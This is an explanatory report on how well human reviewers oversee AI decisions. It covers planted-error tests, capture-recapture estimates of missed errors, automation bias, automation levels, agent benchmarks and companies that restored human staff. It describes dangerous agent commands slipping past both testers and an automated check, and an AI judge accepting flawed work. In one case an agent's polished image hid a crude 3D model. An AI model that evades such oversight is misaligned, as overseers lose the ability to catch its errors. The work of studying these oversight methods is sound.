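Planted errors let a company measure *c*, but it also needs to plant cases where the AI is right, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. If reviewers correct 75 of 100 planted errors, their true correction rate is probably between about 66% and 82%. Forty reviewers who each get one planted error a day would produce 200 results in a five-day week.

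The company should plant errors sparingly. If real errors turn up once in 500 cases and planted ones once in ten, reviewers will become more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors. In the experiment with dangerous commands, each tester saw only one. That design can measure how well a group performs, but it provides almost no information about any one person.

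In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. If the reviewers disagree, someone with more time and information decides. This method can find errors in real cases, including kinds that nobody thought to plant in a test, but it can't reveal an error that both reviewers miss.

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate what two observers both missed. If one reviewer finds *a* real errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total number of errors is *a* × *b* / *m*. The formula assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find than the errors the first reviewer catches.

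We can test that assumption with Anthropic's figures, because the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. The testers refused 143 and the automated check blocked 937. The check missed only six of the commands the testers refused, so both stopped the other 137. The formula therefore estimates a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or 978, which implies that 35 dangerous commands got past both the testers and the check, when 110 actually did.

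The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of the 116 that it let through. A company that uses capture–recapture on its own reviewers should treat the estimated number of errors as a minimum. It also shouldn't assume that a person reviewing decisions after good software will find the errors the software missed.

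### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies themselves cause harm, because having a human in the process makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency that chose it avoid responsibility.

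His point also applies to platforms. In the courier example, seven in ten flagged couriers are honest. A platform ought to explain why it uses such software at all, but it can instead tell critics that a person reviews every case. If the reviewer fails to clear an honest courier, the platform can blame her.

The evidence supports Green's claim about human reviewers fairly well for repetitive approvals, and less well for experts who judge their own kind of case. Even where he is right, that doesn't justify removing the reviewer, because the courier would then have nobody to tell about his stolen phone. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it.

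In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that without concrete standards, virtually any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. They describe a possible test in which reviewers would supervise the AI for a set period while researchers recorded whether the reviewers noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and replaced bad decisions with good ones.

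Testing is expensive, and the results may not apply to another workplace. A company might have to repeat the tests after each software update or change of staff, which is hard for a small business. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist, then testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. A platform that blocks thousands of people a year could reasonably do more, since planting a few hundred test cases costs little compared with running the reviews.

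Testing answers only half of Green's objection. It can show whether reviewers catch wrongful blocks, but not whether a platform should suspend people over a bad photo. A very accurate reviewer might even make such a policy harder to challenge.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. But she then has to work through every case herself, including those she would otherwise have confirmed at a glance.

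As a rough guide to the time involved, people in the fact-checking experiment who didn't see the AI's estimate took about 48 seconds per statement, only 8% longer than people who did. But those who saw the estimate still did much of the checking themselves. If a fraud reviewer normally confirms a flag in 30 seconds and needs three minutes to reach her own view, the 278 flagged couriers will take about 14 hours instead of a little over two. A platform has time to review blocks this way, but not a million chats.

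Deciding first may also fail to reduce overconfidence, and could make it worse if people become attached to their first answer. Software could instead combine the reviewer's opinion with the AI's, which takes no more of the reviewer's time. When Agarwal and colleagues weighed participants' stated probabilities together with the AI's, the result was right 75.3% of the time, about two percentage points better than the participants' own decisions. But an EU platform can't use this method to block couriers if the software makes the final decision.

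Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can even increase over-reliance, but that they help when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone. Two photos side by side would do that, but a paragraph saying that the account "shows suspicious patterns" would not.

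Feedback looks promising and takes only a few minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next round, though their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

Companies can also ask people to approve fewer things. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. But Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands it blocked in the same test, so we can compare only *c*, not *w*. The testers' refusals fell so far after 50 requests that shorter sessions might help people who still have to approve commands one by one, though the study didn't test breaks.

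*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. On a courier platform, a reviewer could spend one day in ten investigating accounts from scratch. The platform would lose a tenth of her reviewing time, and it would need to measure the share of errors she catches before and after the change to know whether the practice was worth the lost time.

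## How much to automate, and what that does to reliability

A company that knows how many errors its reviewers catch still has to decide how much work to automate. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation, from full human control to none.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
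| 1 | Nothing | A worker reads the blender complaint and decides alone |
| 2 | Lists the options | The screen offers a refund, a replacement, a repair or a refusal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen drops the repair |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen proposes a refund of €240 |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | A reviewer clicks "confirm" and the platform blocks the courier |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The block takes effect after 24 hours |
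| 7 | Acts, then always tells a person | The agent pays and adds the refund to a worker's list |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person who asks | The worker can look the refund up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person if the software judges it necessary | The worker hears of the chat only through an alarm |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people altogether | Nobody at the shop can see or change the refund |

The Platform Work Directive effectively limits automation to level 5 when platforms block couriers. Level 6 is also where Baum and Laux's reviewer moves from in the loop to on the loop. Real systems don't always fit one level. The Taobao agent combined levels 8 and 9, because workers could open any of its chats but relied heavily on alarms.

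In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the automation of four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate ratings distinguish platforms that look alike on a single scale. Two platforms might both require a reviewer's click before they block a courier, but on one the reviewer sees only a fraud score, while on the other she checks the logins and calls the courier herself.

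### Reviewing everything can leave more errors

In the earlier example, the AI gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong. The careful reviewer corrects 75% of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. Suppose the AI's 2,000 least certain decisions contain 240 of the 400 errors.

If she reviews only those 2,000 decisions, she corrects 180 errors and misses 60. She also makes about 35 of the 1,760 correct decisions wrong. The 160 errors among the other 8,000 decisions go uncorrected, so about 255 errors remain. If she reviews all 10,000, she misses 100 errors and creates 192 new ones, for a total of 292.

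| What she reviews | Errors left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 96.0% |
| 2,000 decisions picked at random | about 378 | 96.2% |
| All 10,000 decisions | 292 | 97.1% |
| The 2,000 least certain decisions | about 255 | 97.4% |

Full review takes five times as long as selective review and leaves more errors. The AI is wrong in only 2% of the 8,000 confident decisions, so by reviewing them the reviewer would correct 120 errors but introduce about 157. At her level of accuracy, review reduces the number of errors only where the AI is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

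Which of the last two rows has fewer errors depends on how she handles the 8,000 confident decisions. Full review would be better if she wrongly changed fewer than about 1.5% of the correct ones. At 1%, it would leave 196 errors, compared with about 238 for selective review. Full review would also be better if the AI's certainty scores were less informative, so that the 2,000 least certain decisions contained 192 errors or fewer.

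The totals also treat all errors as equally harmful. If one of the AI's errors does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as one of hers, reviewing the 8,000 is worthwhile despite the higher total. That could easily be true for couriers if the AI's errors are mostly wrongful blocks and hers are mostly wrongful clearances. Fatigue weakens the case for reviewing them, since she would probably catch a smaller share of the errors after reading five times as many files.

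### Tasks of many steps

An AI agent that takes on a freelance project may need dozens of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, all the steps in a 20-step project succeed only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

Suppose a person checks the work after every five steps and finds and repairs 80% of the failures. Without help, five steps go right 90.4% of the time. Repairing 80% of the failures raises this to 98.1%, so four rounds of five steps all succeed about 93% of the time.

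Checking along the way helps because a person is more likely to find a mistake in five steps than in twenty, and less work will have been built on it. The number of checks doesn't explain the improvement, since a single check at the end that repaired 80% of failed projects would also bring the success rate to about 93%. If that check caught only half the failures, the success rate would be 83%. An early check can also stop the agent before it does something irreversible, such as publishing a client's unfinished website.

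Checks can also do damage. If each one spoils 2% of the work that was fine, checking after every five steps gives a success rate of 86%, but checking after every step gives 62%, which is worse than not checking at all.

Real projects don't follow this formula closely, because some steps are much harder than others and agents can notice their own mistakes. If failures built up at a constant rate, an agent that completed 20% of ten-hour projects would complete only 4% of twenty-hour ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents did about as well, or slightly better, on real freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but still too hard for the agents, while some coding that would take a person hours takes them minutes. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because hours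 of human work only roughly indicate how many steps an agent takes, but a company shouldn't use a project's length to decide how many checks the project needs.

### What agents can do without help

#### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, took those results from a test it runs with the data company Scale AI. For the test, described in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

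In October 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, ranked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. The top two differ by one project out of 240. When the test launched a year earlier, the best agent scored 2.5%.

Agents still fail about four projects in five, and the successful ones are expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for the earlier model Fable 5, and 15.8% of its projects were accepted. If every project had used the full budget, each accepted one would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. Someone would still have had to sort the good work from the bad.

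Some of that sorting is easy. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that 35.7% of the failed projects it analyzed were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. A simple program can reject an empty file. The largest group, at 45.6%, was poor-quality work, and judging that usually takes someone who knows the trade.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this judgement with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on older models' work, then tested it on newer models. Human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a reviewer could discover only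 by opening the 3D model.

Results still improved when a separate AI agent only criticised the work, leaving the first agent to revise it. A freelance platform could therefore let an AI critic send work back for revision, but should be wary of letting it approve the final version.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on this test wouldn't mean AI could take over whole occupations, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, has since tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models earned 65% of the available points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four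 others, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

#### Simple jobs, with and without feedback

In *UpBench*, Upwork researchers Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much one round of human feedback helps AI agents. They selected 322 real jobs that were deliberately simple, with a fixed price and clear requirements. Experienced freelancers broke each job down into 5 to 20 criteria. An agent completed a job only if it met every criterion the freelancers had marked as critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer explained which criteria it had missed, and the agent could try once more.

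| Model (2025) | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Feedback helped every model, but roughly four in five retries still failed. Some of the gain may have come just from having another try. The agents also received the list of criteria for the job, which few clients would write out, but the agents had no web access. These models are now old, and newer ones would presumably complete more jobs.

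The results varied widely by type of work. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 68% to 84% on software jobs but only from 21% to 27% on administrative support, which is mainly data entry and transcription. Work that sounds routine therefore isn't necessarily safe to leave unchecked.

Yi and colleagues use what is in effect the cost rule for routing cases to decide when feedback is worth paying for. If a round of feedback costs $10 and raises the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. For the most valuable jobs, they would have a person do all the work. Their formula treats a failed job as worth nothing, which overstates the value of using the AI if the client doesn't notice the failure and uses the work.

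#### Customer service, once and repeatedly

The Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service, which is usually tested with *τ-bench* (2024) and its successors. The agent chats with a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes orders, and must follow a written policy. The original covers retail and airlines. τ²-bench added telecom support, where the customer must also take steps such as changing a phone setting. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that τ³-bench added banking and voice calls.

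A shop's refund agent will meet the same kind of request thousands of times, so it isn't enough for it to succeed once. *τ-bench* therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* separate tries at a task all succeed, averaged over all tasks. If *c* of *n* tries at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in three of four tries scores 75% for one try. For two tries it scores 3/6, or 50%, and for four tries zero.

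When τ-bench launched in 2024, the best agents solved fewer than half of its tasks on a single try, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight tries. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of the telecom tasks and 82.0% of the retail tasks in its successor, τ²-bench.

Those scores are for a single try, and the success rate over repeated tries could be much lower. If every retail task were equally hard for an agent that scores 82%, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 20% of them. If it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would stay at 82%. For telecom, where the single-try score is 98.7%, the figure would be between 90% and 98.7%. A company should therefore ask for results on repeated tries unless the single-try score is close to perfect. *SEATauBench* measures consistency by dividing the repeated-try score by the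 single-try score, so an agent that scores 80% on one try and 60% on four has a consistency of 0.75.

If the agent always fails the same tasks, a routing rule can send those to a worker, but no rule based on the type of request will find failures that happen at random. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that many requests are simple enough for a cheap automated process, but a meaningful share are hard because the customer has several linked goals, sets conditions or has to confirm a change. It would make sense to send these harder requests to a person first.

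*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to measuring reliability, partly because its refund rules are explicit enough to show when an agent breaks them. But *J-tau* (2026) finds that some τ-bench tasks are unsolvable or have more than one right answer, and that the way the benchmark combines scores overestimates some models. An agent can also leave the database in the right state while annoying the customer, as the fall in ratings on Taobao suggests.

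### What happens when the automation fails

An average success rate doesn't measure how well people cope when the software breaks down. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage. With more automation, people and software together performed better in routine use, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people performed worse, and they had a poorer understanding of what was going on.

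The harm was most likely when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. On a courier platform, this makes it safer for the software to put the two photos side by side than to recommend a block. If an update to a phone's camera made honest couriers' selfies match poorly, a reviewer used to comparing photos would probably notice sooner than one used to confirming recommendations.

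More automation can still be better overall. Suppose it raises reliability from 95% to 98% on normal days but lowers it from 90% to 70% on days when the software fails. Average reliability still rises as long as the software fails on fewer than about 13% of days. But the extra errors are concentrated on those days, and a small team may be unable to correct them before customers and couriers suffer.

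Later researchers have disputed how far the finding extends. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no such trade-off among trained operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study hadn't properly tested the effect. The dispute matters less for gig workers who review files after brief training, because nuclear operators are trained far more extensively.

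#### Loss of skill

People who rely on software for long enough may also become worse at working without it. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish medical centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Before the centres introduced AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months after they started using AI for some patients, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

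New workers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

Neither study involved customer service. Still, a worker who has only watched an AI agent handle refunds would plausibly have similar trouble noticing when it misreads an exception in the returns policy, or taking over all the chats when it breaks down.

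### Companies that brought people back

Klarna's reversal in customer service shows how a company can misjudge how much to automate. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people to work remotely, in an arrangement he compared to Uber's, so that customers could always reach a person.

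Klarna kept using automation, however, and said in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna mainly restored the customer's option of talking to a person.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, admitting that it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business factors. A bot can answer thousands of calls without reducing the staff's workload if the total number of calls rises or the remaining ones take longer.

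These cases don't show how often such cuts fail, because reversals make the news, while a company that automates its service without trouble has little reason to announce it. Neither company published error rates, so the cases are better evidence about planning and service quality than about whether the AI made correct decisions.

### Fewer checks or more as models improve?

The main argument for fewer checks is that when an AI is already accurate, reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. If the AI in the 10,000-decision example improved to only 100 errors, having the same careful reviewer check every decision would more than double the total number of errors. Axios quotes Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist who also works for Amazon, saying "not all humans are trustworthy", and suggests that the human in the loop may turn out to be a placeholder.

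Gradual progress in AI would make it easier to remove checks safely, because a company could relax them step by step as its own error rates fall. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It reports that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. But a steady trend across thousands of tasks doesn't rule out a sudden change in one of them. A new model might handle late parcels better and warranty claims worse.

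The case for more checks is that companies give better models more to do. If the error rate halves from 4% to 2% but the AI goes from 10,000 decisions to 50,000, errors rise from 400 to 1,000. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, as with the bathroom picture that hid a crude 3D model. And a shop that trusts its agent with €20 refunds may soon let it approve refunds of €2,000, although its good record on small claims is weak evidence of how it will handle large ones.

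In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation should match the authority it gives an AI to its ability to test, contain and oversee the system. Too much authority creates risk, and too little creates unnecessary friction. They do not accept that more autonomy is progress in itself. Their proposal is a hypothesis drawn from interviews with 18 senior practitioners who use AI to develop software or build it into their products, in industries from banking to defence. They leave it to others to test, but it fits the refund agent well. The shop should raise the payment limit only after testing the agent on large claims.

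The argument for fewer checks is convincing for routine approvals, but it doesn't apply to audit samples, because an auditor can measure the error rate without changing every decision she disagrees with. To keep the same relative precision, an audit sample has to grow as the AI improves, from about 750 decisions at an error rate of 2% to about 3,000 at 0.5%. A company that stops approving small refunds one by one should therefore use some of the hours it saves for auditing, especially in the weeks after it changes the model.
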